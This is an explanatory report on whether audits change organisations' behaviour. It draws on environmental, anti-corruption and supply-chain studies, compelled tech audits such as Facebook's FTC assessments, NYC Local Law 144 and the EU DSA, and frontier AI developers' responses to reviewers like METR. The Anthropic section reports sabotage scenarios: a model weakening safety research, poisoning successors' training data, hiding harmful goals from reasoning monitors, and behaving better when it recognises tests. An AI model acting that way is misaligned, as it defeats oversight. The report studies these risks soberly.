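In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) argued that a facility's legal environment affects whether its symbolic promise to regulate itself leads to better compliance. They studied American facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

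Facilities with poor records were significantly less likely to keep such promises. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can draw on an organisation's wish to do the right thing, but cannot replace deterrence-based enforcement. This agrees with their findings on firms that reported their own violations.

This evidence is weaker than evidence from a lottery, because the facilities chose whether to make a promise. Still, it suggests that an auditor should not trust every firm equally. If a firm has left several action plans unfinished, the auditor has reason to ask for proof earlier and check more of it.

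### Publicity

Publicity can punish an organisation when no court or regulator does, and it can also warn others. Avis and colleagues found that in Brazilian municipalities with local media, corruption fell by 7.5% when an additional neighbouring municipality was audited. Mayors there were more likely to hear about the neighbour's audit. The effect reached people whom no auditor had visited, so publicity could influence more organisations without the expense of auditing each one.

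But more information will not always help. Avis and colleagues used their model to simulate telling every municipality about its neighbours' audits, and the effect was modest. Some mayors would learn that audits were more common than they had thought, and others that they were rarer.

Publicity also seems to work only when its audience can act on it. In the Indonesian experiment, the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. The audits reduced missing spending most where the village head faced re-election within two years, and Olken's estimates suggest that only about 6% went missing there. He could not separate the effect of the public reading from that of the audit itself, because every audited village had both, but the result makes sense if officials feared losing votes.

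Olken also tested whether villagers could do the checking themselves. He sent hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending, and attendance rose by about 40%. This did not measurably reduce the total amount missing. It did reduce missing wages, probably because workers knew what they had earned and had a personal reason to complain, while few villagers had the same reason to count the loads of gravel.

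The effects of publicity can also fade. Avis and colleagues cite research on Puerto Rico, where audit reports published just before an election reduced corruption briefly, but the improvement had disappeared by later rounds of audits. Voters could punish a mayor only at the next election, so a mayor may have had less reason to avoid corruption once it had passed.

Customers could play a similar role for private firms if they knew which firm had the problem. Schools did not know this after the ICO's edtech audits. The studies of villages and municipalities make it plausible that naming firms would make them fix problems faster, but do not show how large the effect would be or how many firms would refuse an audit to avoid being named.

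### Notice, skill and return visits

Short and colleagues found little evidence that supply-chain auditors recorded more violations when they arrived unannounced, even though a firm with several weeks' notice can hide its problems. The difference was about 0.2 violations per audit, on an average of 6.5, and could easily have been due to chance.

Surprise can still matter when a firm can hide a problem temporarily. A factory can unlock a fire exit just before an announced visit and lock it again afterwards, but a weak wall will still be weak after a month's notice. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors arranged their visits in advance, which gave factories time to turn on their pollution controls, and back-checkers arrived unannounced. The combination worked well, but the experiment did not test whether surprise was necessary.

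Advance notice also has advantages that the cooperative account would predict. The right staff can be present, managers can find the records, and a firm may fix a problem before the auditor sees it. If the fix lasts, the audit has changed practice even though the auditor never records the problem. An auditor can test whether it lasts by arranging the first visit in advance and making a later one unannounced.

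Supply-chain audit teams with more training recorded more violations. Each additional course completed by a team's best-trained member was associated with about 0.14 more recorded violations, or roughly one more for every seven courses. The courses taught skills such as spotting a manipulated payroll. Short and colleagues found no significant difference for teams with graduate degrees, so specific training may be more useful than general education.

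Audit teams with both men and women recorded 7% more violations than all-male teams. Auditors told the researchers that most workers in these factories were women, who spoke more openly to female auditors, while male managers might find it harder to open up to women. A mixed team could therefore hear from both. This supports the cooperative view that auditors depend on what people are willing to tell them.

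A recorded violation has to be fixed before anyone benefits. In *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016) asked whether programmes that brands set up to protect their own reputations could improve working conditions at all. They identified several circumstances in which codes of conduct and monitoring were more likely to accompany better labour standards.

Repeat audits provide some evidence that factories fix violations. Compared with a factory's first audit in the data, auditors recorded about 0.9 fewer violations at the second, 2.2 fewer at the third and 2.8 fewer at the fourth. The cooperative account predicts this decline, but factories might also have become better at hiding problems. Brands may also have stopped ordering from the worst factories, in which case later audits would mainly cover factories that had improved.

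Auditors who had visited a factory before recorded fewer violations, so always sending the same people could lose some of the benefit of returning. Short and colleagues recommended rotating auditors. A new team would need time to learn how the factory works, but it could start from the previous team's report.

### Binding contracts

A contract can create a penalty where the law does not. In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed about 1,100 factory workers. Short and colleagues write that intense public pressure led many global retailers to sign a legally binding agreement, the Bangladesh Accord. The retailers promised to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on fire safety and structural improvements at their suppliers' factories.

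Unlike an ordinary supply-chain audit, the agreement came with money from the retailers and was legally binding. A small factory may not be able to afford to strengthen its columns when an auditor tells it to, so the retailers' money could let it finish repairs it had agreed to make. Because their promise was legally binding, the retailers could not quietly abandon it once newspapers stopped covering the issue.

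Other retailers joined a rival scheme with weaker obligations, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. A simple comparison of the two schemes' repair rates would not settle whether binding terms matter, because retailers chose which scheme to join, and those willing to sign stronger terms may also have been more willing to pay. Factories in both schemes also faced the same public alarm after the collapse, which would have encouraged repairs whatever the contracts required.

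The argument for binding contracts therefore rests more on reasoning and on the evidence about consequences than on a controlled test. The Brazilian results suggest that organisations respond when they expect legal trouble, and an enforceable contract is one way to make them expect it. Such a contract would work only if somebody had the right to enforce it and was willing to do so against a business partner.

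### How strong is the evidence for each feature?

The table ranks the features by how confident we can be that they change what organisations do. Evidence that a feature changes what auditors report counts for less than evidence that it changes behaviour or outcomes.

| Feature | Best study | Effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent appointment, central payment, back-checks and accuracy pay, as a package | Duflo and colleagues, 2013 | About 80% fewer false reports of compliance, and less pollution | High for honest reporting, moderate for pollution, low for any single part |
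| A certain audit instead of an unlikely one | Olken | Missing spending down by about eight percentage points | Fairly high |
| Legal consequences after a bad report | Avis and colleagues | Corruption 8% lower after an earlier audit, mostly through legal risk | High for the fall, moderate for the reason |
| A safety inspection | The federal trial described by Arnold Ventures | 3% fewer serious injuries | Moderate |
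| More inspections at random, with heavy penalties rare | Duflo and colleagues, 2018 | Only slightly better compliance | Fairly high that the effect was small |
| Publicity | Avis and colleagues | Corruption 7.5% lower after a neighbour's audit, where there were local media | Moderate for politicians, low for firms |
| Repeated audits | Short and colleagues | 2.8 fewer recorded violations by the fourth audit | Low to moderate |
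| Better-trained auditors | Short and colleagues | 0.14 more recorded violations per course | Moderate for finding problems, low for fixing them |
| Unannounced visits | Short and colleagues | No clear difference in recorded violations | Low |
| A binding contract with money for repairs | The Bangladesh Accord | No controlled estimate | Low |

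## Do audits imposed on technology companies work better than audits they agree to?

Imposed audits do not reliably work better than audits companies agree to. A law or settlement can require an audit but still let the company choose the auditor, supply the evidence or decide whether the rule applies to it. Facebook's assessor, hired under a US settlement order, approved the company's privacy controls for a period in which Facebook knew about a major misuse of its users' data. A New York City law on hiring software has produced few published audits. The clearest improvement came after researchers tested face analysis software without the companies' consent and published the results with the companies' names.

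Nobody has compared similar technology companies under compelled and consensual audits, so we cannot determine from these cases how much difference compulsion makes. They are more useful for seeing where compelled audits go wrong.

### Facebook's privacy assessments

In 2011 Facebook settled charges over its privacy practices with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The resulting 2012 order required the company to have an outside firm assess its privacy practices every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, the Daily Herald reported, and the FTC was supposed to approve and monitor the process.

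In 2015 Facebook discovered that the developer of a quiz app had sold information harvested from users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, according to Nextgov's *FTC's Facebook Audit Didn't Catch Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018). The harvest affected 87 million people. PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 still found that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness". The public could read the assessment only after EPIC (2018), a privacy campaign group, obtained a redacted copy through a freedom of information request. That copy does not make clear whether Facebook had told PwC about the sale.

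PwC examined a statement by Facebook's managers that their privacy programme worked. An assessor can do this carefully and still miss a serious problem. Suppose managers list 50 controls, including a staff review of every new app. The assessor samples 40 reviews, confirms that staff completed them and approves the control. If the list includes no check on what developers do with the data afterwards, the assessor may never look for one.

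PwC might have reached the same opinion even if Facebook had told it everything. It concluded that the controls gave "reasonable assurance" of protecting users' information, which allows for some failures. But a failure affecting 87 million people would have been hard to dismiss as minor.

William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told reporters that the United States had been trying to oversee companies "on the cheap". The FTC's order made Facebook pay for the assessments, which saved public money but left the FTC dependent on a firm Facebook chose.

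The FTC tightened the terms in 2019, when it fined Facebook $5 billion and imposed a new order. The assessor must now gather and test evidence independently, rather than rely mainly on managers' assertions. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, and the company must not mislead the assessor. In May 2023 the FTC said that an assessor working under the new order had found gaps and weaknesses that posed substantial risks to the public. Facebook's parent company, Meta, rejected the agency's wider accusations.

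Facebook was under a compulsory audit both times, but the later assessor reported far more gaps in its privacy programme. The new order also set stricter standards for the programme, so some of the gaps may reflect rules that didn't exist in 2017. Even so, the contrast resembles the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors reported more violations once the factories no longer controlled their work. The contrast is evidence of more honest reporting, but we would need to know what Facebook fixed afterwards to say that its practices improved.

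### New York City's law on hiring software

Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, employers in New York City that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must get an independent audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each racial group and sex by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate. A ratio below 0.8 breaks the four-fifths rule, which many of the recruitment firms the ICO audited also used.

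The law sets no minimum ratio, and an employer that finds its tool is biased does not have to fix it or stop using it. Supporters hoped publication would be enough, because candidates could avoid unfair employers and employers would then look for fairer tools.

Job candidates can use an audit only if they can find it. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

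These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it, for instance because its score counts for more than any other factor. Two employers could buy the same product, and only the one whose recruiters gave the score the most weight would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool. An employer with no published audit might therefore use no such tool, believe its tool is exempt, or be ignoring the law, an uncertainty that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

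A compulsory audit that leaves employers this much discretion is close to a consensual one, because an employer can avoid it without refusing, by describing its hiring process in a way that puts it outside the law. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. Some said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition. Campaigners had asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because they expected employers to use it to avoid the law.

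Employers also have a good reason to hide a bad result. A published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected candidate or a federal regulator bring a discrimination case. At $1,500 a day, the maximum fine for a single continuing violation is $547,500 a year. If publishing the result created a 5% chance of a $10 million claim, and hiding it created a 5% chance of the maximum fine, the expected cost would be $500,000 for publishing and about $27,000 for hiding. Several audit providers said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

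### What the published audits contain

Wright and colleagues collected 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8, although people in the audit industry had said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, failed to meet that threshold. Employers with good results may have been more willing to publish them.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found worse results in a larger collection. Of the 116 audits they analysed, all published by November 2024, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because the earlier result counts ratios and this one counts audits. If an audit has 20 ratios and each has an independent 3% chance of being below 0.8, the chance that at least one is below 0.8 is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%.

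Missing information makes even the good results uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculations. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could change a group's selection rate:

selected ÷ (applied + unknown) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applied + unknown)

Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be women. The impact ratio for women is 0.9, which looks fine. If another 25 applicants of unknown sex were all women and the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.12. If it rejected them all, the rate for women would be 45 ÷ 125, or 36%, and the ratio would fall to 0.72. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The share drops to 28% if the unknown applicants have the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones.

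Some audits had little connection to real applicants. The law allows test data when an employer has too few records, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Such an audit could satisfy an employer's lawyer without measuring how the tool treats candidates.

Auditors also had trouble getting data because the law binds employers, but the vendors that built the tools often hold the records. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that confidentiality agreements blocked their access. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women. Other auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city's rules prohibit this. The ICO had found recruitment firms making similar guesses.

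### Did employers change?

The law did change some behaviour. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. If the tools are biased, this protects candidates in New York but not in other cities, and we don't know whether the people who replaced the tools were any fairer.

Some auditors also described clients becoming more willing to act as the audit went on. One compared this to the stages of grief, from denying that the tool was biased to accepting that it was. Another said clients who had been "frugal" with their data gave full access after early results pointed to a problem. Several thought the law had encouraged clients to adopt broader policies on AI. This supports the cooperative account, but some of these auditors also sell the broader services, and interviews cannot establish whether hiring became fairer.

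Even employers that published one audit did not always publish another. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports from 2023 but 2024 successors for only 13. Some employers may have stopped using their tools. Others replaced the old report at the same web address, so readers who had not saved a copy could not check for improvement.

### The regulator's own audit

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged this enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Their review was much like a back-check,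 but of the regulator's work instead of a private auditor's.

The complaints system did not help much either. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's information line, and 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Candidates also rarely know that software rejected them, so few complaints are poor evidence that employers are following the law.

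The department responded much as the ICO's audited firms had. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post by Timko and Schmidt for a consultancy that sells these bias audits. It agreed to train staff, track complaints and monitor whether employers renewed their audits. It also agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools, which could make its reviews much better.

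The department accepted some of the Comptroller's recommendations, but it declined to search for violations nobody had complained about or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Those were probably the recommendations most likely to lead to fines. The department said it lacked resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Its refusals are more informative than its acceptances, because employers now know they have little to fear unless somebody complains.

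### Yearly audits of large platforms in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) leaves companies less room to decide whether they need an audit. Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that auditors must assess compliance with all the platform's DSA obligations to "a reasonable level of assurance".

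The standard audit risk model helps explain what that phrase involves. It multiplies three chances to estimate the risk that an auditor approves a company that is breaking the rules:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a breach would arise if the company had no safeguards. Control risk is the chance that the safeguards miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) notes that the draft EU rules told auditors to account for all three. Multiplying made-up values of 50%, 40% and 25% gives an audit risk of 5%. Facebook's first assessments were weaker because they relied on the company's own account. An auditor who does this might have a detection risk of 90% for anything the company leaves out, which would raise the audit risk to 18%.

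Article 37, reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), requires the auditor to give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Any opinion other than "positive" must come with specific recommendations and a timeframe for carrying them out. The platform then has a month to adopt an audit implementation report that explains how it will carry out each recommendation, or justifies its refusal and describes any alternative. It must later publish both the audit report and the implementation report, though it can remove confidential material.

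This goes further than the ICO's action plans, which the edtech firms could keep private. If a platform has to defend a refusal in public and face another auditor the next year, its acceptance of a recommendation should be better evidence that it means to act. The Commission can also fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act. But the platform still selects and pays the auditor, as the Gujarat factories did before the experiment. The Act limits this conflict of interest by banning fees that depend on the result and restricting other work the auditor does for the platform.

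An implementation report written a month after the audit contains mostly promises. The yearly cycle is more valuable because a later auditor can check whether the platform kept them. Readers would have to follow each finding from year to year instead of comparing totals. If a platform had ten negative findings one year and six the next, it might have fixed four problems, or fixed eight and created four new ones. The total could also fall because a new auditor was more lenient.

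The first audits for YouTube and Google Maps covered 28 August 2023 to 31 May 2024. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) cites these and other published reports, including those for Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and Apple's App Store. Outsiders can therefore look up the report for a named product, although some public versions, such as Pinterest's, are redacted. The audits are yearly, so a third round fell due in 2026. Three rounds are enough to distinguish repairs that lasted from those made just before an audit. The DSA has the strongest design of the compulsory schemes here, but that doesn't show that platforms made the repairs.

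### Public tests that nobody agreed to

Researchers can sometimes test a product without the company's permission or any legal power. They usually call this an audit, although it is closer to an external evaluation.

*Gender Shades* is the best-known example. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used pictures of members of parliament to test commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. The products of IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. The researchers named the companies when they published the results in 2018.

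In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the *Gender Shades* test in August 2018. All three companies named in the original audit had released new versions within seven months of it, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not named. The error rates on darker-skinned women were 31.4% for Amazon and 22.5% for Kairos.

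This is much better evidence of change than an acceptance rate, because the researchers measured the product itself. But it doesn't prove that naming the companies caused the improvement. The researchers didn't choose the named companies at random, and those companies may have had more staff to work on the problem or already planned an update. The original study also did not include Amazon or Kairos, as a commentary in Communications of the ACM points out, so we know their error rates were high in 2018 but not whether they had been rising or falling.

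Later events strengthen the case for publicity. *Actionable Auditing* named Amazon, which then released an updated version of its system. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai in October 2019. They used photographs of 80 celebrities, divided equally among darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men and women. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy.

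| Company | Earlier public test of guessing sex? | Gap in guessing sex | Gap in guessing age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 0.25 | 29.47 |
| Amazon | Yes | 0.50 | 29.10 |
| Clarifai | No | 19.10 | 11.21 |

The software also got better at guessing sex from photographs outside the original test, so the companies had not merely tuned it to the politicians in that test. Testing less famous people would still be useful, because the companies may have trained the software on pictures of celebrities.

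The improvement does not seem to have reached other tasks. Microsoft and Amazon had almost closed the gap on the task that researchers had publicly tested, but each had a gap of about 29 points in guessing age. Clarifai had a smaller age gap, but it guessed age correctly only 55% of the time overall. Raji and colleagues suggested that public audits may encourage companies to fix only what the audits measure. That is plausible, but guessing age is harder, and no earlier measurement shows whether the age gap had also been shrinking.

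The people who needed protection may not have been the companies' customers. Raji and colleagues noted that companies were offering face analysis to police and immigration authorities. A more accurate tool can reduce mistaken identifications, but it can also make it easier to watch people who are already heavily policed. Software that sorts everyone into male or female can harm transgender people even when its error rate is low. So a test can show that a company improved its product without showing that the product should be used.

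Researchers could run these tests because the companies sold access to their software, but they could not demand the training data or internal records. When Raji and colleagues wanted to know which celebrities each company's software could name, Clarifai provided a full list and Microsoft had published a related dataset, but Amazon did not disclose its list. Outsiders would find it even harder to test a model that a company uses only internally, or to check how well a company protects a model from theft.

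### What compulsion adds

Mandatory audits are most useful for reaching companies that would refuse a voluntary one. Those companies may have the most to hide, and improving voluntary audits won't help if they never take part. A law can also require publication of the findings and let a regulator punish companies that ignore them.

Imposing an audit doesn't guarantee any of the other conditions for a useful audit. If problems are spread evenly across firms, the share of problems that an audit scheme fixes is the share of firms audited, multiplied by the share of their problems that auditors find and the share of found problems that firms fix. The figures below are made up to show how much these conditions matter.

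| Scheme | Firms audited | Problems found | Found problems fixed | All problems fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 20% | 80% | 50% | 8% |
| Compulsory, relying on firms' own accounts | 90% | 20% | 40% | 7% |
| Compulsory, with auditors gathering evidence | 90% | 60% | 40% | 22% |
| The same, but firms decide whether it applies | 10% | 60% | 40% | 2% |

A compulsory audit scheme can do worse than a voluntary one if firms become guarded or can exempt themselves. The comparison is slightly biased toward the voluntary scheme, because careful firms are more likely to volunteer and probably have fewer problems to find.

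The New York case also suggests that lawmakers should consider what happens to a company that honestly publishes a bad audit result. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for firms that find, report and correct their own violations. New York City offers employers no similar protection against discrimination claims, and it could not easily do so alone because many of those claims fall under federal law. If protection applied only after an employer had fixed its tool and an auditor had checked the fix, employers would have a reason to publish bad results but could not keep using a biased tool.

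## What have frontier AI developers done with outside reviewers' findings?

Frontier developers have acted on many findings from outside reviewers, mainly when a reviewer asked for a specific technical change that would take days or weeks. They have been less willing to accept limits on their later decisions. In the best-documented case, OpenAI carried out eight of a reviewer's 17 recommendations, including five of the six urgent ones. The sixth asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model is dangerous, and OpenAI did not publish any.

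The companies agreed to all the reviews described here. Each review covered particular models, a report or an incident, so it was narrower than a full audit. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, carried out three of the reviews. It described in unusual detail the terms it worked under, so readers can see what each company allowed as well as what it changed.

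### OpenAI's safety tests for gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI cannot recall such a model if someone adapts it to help make weapons or attack computers, so before the release it retrained the model as an attacker might. It then tested whether the retrained model was capable enough in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity to reach "High", a danger threshold in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI concluded that it was not.

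OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), it said it wanted a review rather than a repeat of the tests because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure to run them. The reviewers read an early draft of the research paper, details of the training data and results from an earlier model. They also had a one-hour session to question the researchers.

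OpenAI limited the reviewers to recommendations that concerned additional tests or better ways to bring out dangerous abilities, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and would take no more than 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. OpenAI did not ask METR whether to release the model. METR made 17 recommendations, and after the release it read the published paper to check what OpenAI had done.

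| Type of recommendation | Made | Carried out | Urgent ones made | Urgent ones carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing out the model's full abilities | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, one more than METR did. The difference is probably the urgent request for clear risk criteria, which OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists as implemented but METR scored as only partly addressed.

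Some of the completed work changed how OpenAI tested its models. One of the biology tests, ProtocolQA, measures whether a model can work out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment. An earlier version had overstated models' ability, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. OpenAI also gave the retrained model extra practice on laboratory instructions containing deliberate errors, which could have raised its score. If the model had then crossed the threshold, OpenAI would have had a strong reason to delay or cancel the release.

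METR was fairly generous in judging whether OpenAI had followed its recommendations. It had asked for graphs showing how scores in biology and cybersecurity rose as the model did more work on each question. OpenAI wrote in its model card that it had added graphs for both subjects. METR found such graphs for only one test but still counted the recommendation as carried out.

The implementation rate, checked by the reviewer, was 47%. The 14-day limit had already excluded slower work, so this rate covers only fairly quick jobs. OpenAI did best on the urgent recommendations, whereas the police forces that the ICO audited seem to have done worst on theirs. But only six items were urgent, so a different decision on one of them would change the rate for urgent items by 17 percentage points.

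### What OpenAI did not adopt

The model card combines the recommendations of all three reviewers. OpenAI wrote that it had acted on 11 of 22, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had labelled urgent. These totals do not fit METR's. If METR made 17 recommendations and labelled six urgent, the other two reviewers made only five, so at most 11 could have been urgent. OpenAI may have merged similar recommendations or used different labels, but outsiders cannot tell without the full list.

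OpenAI gave public reasons for rejecting three urgent recommendations. These probably came from the other reviewers, since METR wrote that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of METR's.

- One reviewer wanted the model to make several attempts at every test and keep the best. OpenAI had done some of this already and expected little benefit from running everything again.
- Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the risk thresholds because it reflects real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test measured something its other tests did not, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for the release.
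- The third was to estimate how much an open model could help with requests that closed models refuse. OpenAI answered that its closed models hardly ever refused the harmless stand-in tasks used for testing, so the comparison would reveal little.

Outsiders can at least dispute these reasons. The decision about ProtocolQA was especially important because an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA. Without that test, o3 would have beaten the baseline on all of them, but OpenAI has not published the criteria that determine whether this would have made it a High-capability model.

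METR's unmet urgent recommendation was that OpenAI clearly explain those criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed to count as High. OpenAI first answered that it uses "a holistic process" that weighs test results, possible threats, safeguards and other evidence. METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, and OpenAI then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

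Both answers can be true, because a company can set a threshold for test scores and still use judgement in applying it. An internal threshold may also constrain the company's staff, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company has changed it.

Publishing the criteria would have constrained OpenAI's later decisions, which rerunning a test did not. If OpenAI had announced that any model beating the experts on all four biology tests would count as High, it would have had to treat a later model that did so as High or explain publicly why it had changed the rule. OpenAI added another biology test during this period, and o3 fell short of the expert threshold on that one too. The new test may well be better, since its questions use procedures that are not available online. Without a published rule, however, outsiders can't tell how OpenAI would classify a model that beat the experts on ProtocolQA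 but failed the new test.

As a compromise, METR suggested that companies that need to update their tests could share each new set of thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running the evaluations that use them. This would take little work, and the main drawback for the company would be losing some freedom over future releases. That loss may explain why OpenAI found five urgent technical requests easier to meet.

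### OpenAI's control over the published review

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its review to OpenAI for approval. METR wrote that this did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI requested one material edit. METR had compared the published paper with an earlier draft when discussing how OpenAI responded to the request for clear risk criteria. OpenAI considered the draft confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison.

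A company has ordinary reasons to keep drafts private, because researchers need to be able to change their minds. But this edit affected the part of the review where OpenAI had done least. Because METR disclosed the edit, readers know what kind of information is missing and that the draft differed from the paper in some relevant way. They cannot tell whether the draft was more or less specific about the criteria.

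OpenAI has said that it reviews outside testers' publications to protect confidential information and check facts, but extracts from its contracts give it broader power. They require written approval before a tester publishes anything, and do not limit the grounds on which OpenAI can withhold it. They also treat the testers' own work and the terms of the agreement as confidential. A tester who found something embarrassing would therefore have to rely largely on OpenAI's restraint. OpenAI has approved several critical or mixed reports, including METR's, but the public would not see any reports it blocked.

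### Anthropic's report on sabotage

METR had much fuller access when it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that an AI system takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It might, for example, quietly weaken safety research or tamper with its successors' training data. Anthropic argued that the risk from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

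Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of its sabotage risk report in August 2025, along with an internal critique by its own staff. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company also answered a checklist of the assumptions behind METR's judgement, including that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, in case those answers were misleading. Anthropic let it contact staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one by the time of publication. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, although a single interview is a weak check.

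METR agreed with the main conclusion that the risk was very low. Its most serious disagreements concerned three parts of the argument:

- Anthropic relied partly on monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. METR thought a model might follow a harmful goal without writing anything about it.
- Anthropic tested how its models behaved in staged situations. METR thought a model might recognise these as tests more easily than Anthropic allowed, and behave better than it otherwise would.
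- Anthropic did not explain how it had judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning training data. If the company took few precautions, these might be easier than they sounded.

METR still thought the conclusion was sound, mostly because the models had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm. These reasons are weaker support for future reports, since newer models can do more.

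The review led Anthropic to correct a factual claim. Anthropic had initially told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing about cheating may learn to cheat without writing about it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Without METR's question, the published report might have been more reassuring than the evidence justified.

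Anthropic made other changes too. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones. The total fell from 23 to 12, but some of the 12 were new, so Anthropic and METR must have resolved more than 11 of the original issues. The counts do not show whether Anthropic rewrote arguments, supplied missing evidence or persuaded METR that its objections were mistaken.

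METR also recommended that Anthropic avoid unnecessary training pressure on written reasoning, and it found the steps Anthropic suggested for future models promising. In a public document about a later model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic described how it had dealt with the problem. This is some evidence that METR's criticism still influenced Anthropic after the report, though METR did not check whether the training itself had changed.

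METR made seven other recommendations, including keeping better records of incidents, testing whether monitors catch models deliberately built to misbehave, and removing discussions of AI scheming from training data. Measuring the review's lasting effect would require tracking each of these, and the 12 remaining issues, through Anthropic's later reports and practices. A later report that merely reached the same overall conclusion would not show whether Anthropic had taken up the criticisms.

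Anthropic handled publication differently from OpenAI. It also had the right to read METR's review in advance, but it requested no changes. Anthropic marked each redaction in its own report and asked METR to comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. METR judged that they protected commercial secrets or prevented misuse. METR also recommended a public summary of some redacted evidence on how the models compared, and Anthropic added one. Readers still could not see the redacted text, but METR had seen it and could object.

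Anthropic had already released both models, so the review could not delay them. The company would have found it harder to be this open if a critical finding had threatened a release date.

### Flaws found by government testers

Some of the fastest fixes have come in response to findings from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government bodies that test frontier models by agreement with developers. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day. UK AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of the reports led to engineering changes. Anthropic wrote the same month that it had restructured its safeguards because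 of one weakness found in government testing.

These are changes to products, and OpenAI made its repair in one day, while organisations took months to act on many of the ICO's recommendations. OpenAI also had a stronger incentive to act, even if the tester could not penalise it, because a security flaw can hurt customers and embarrass the company, and engineers may be able to fix it without delaying other work.

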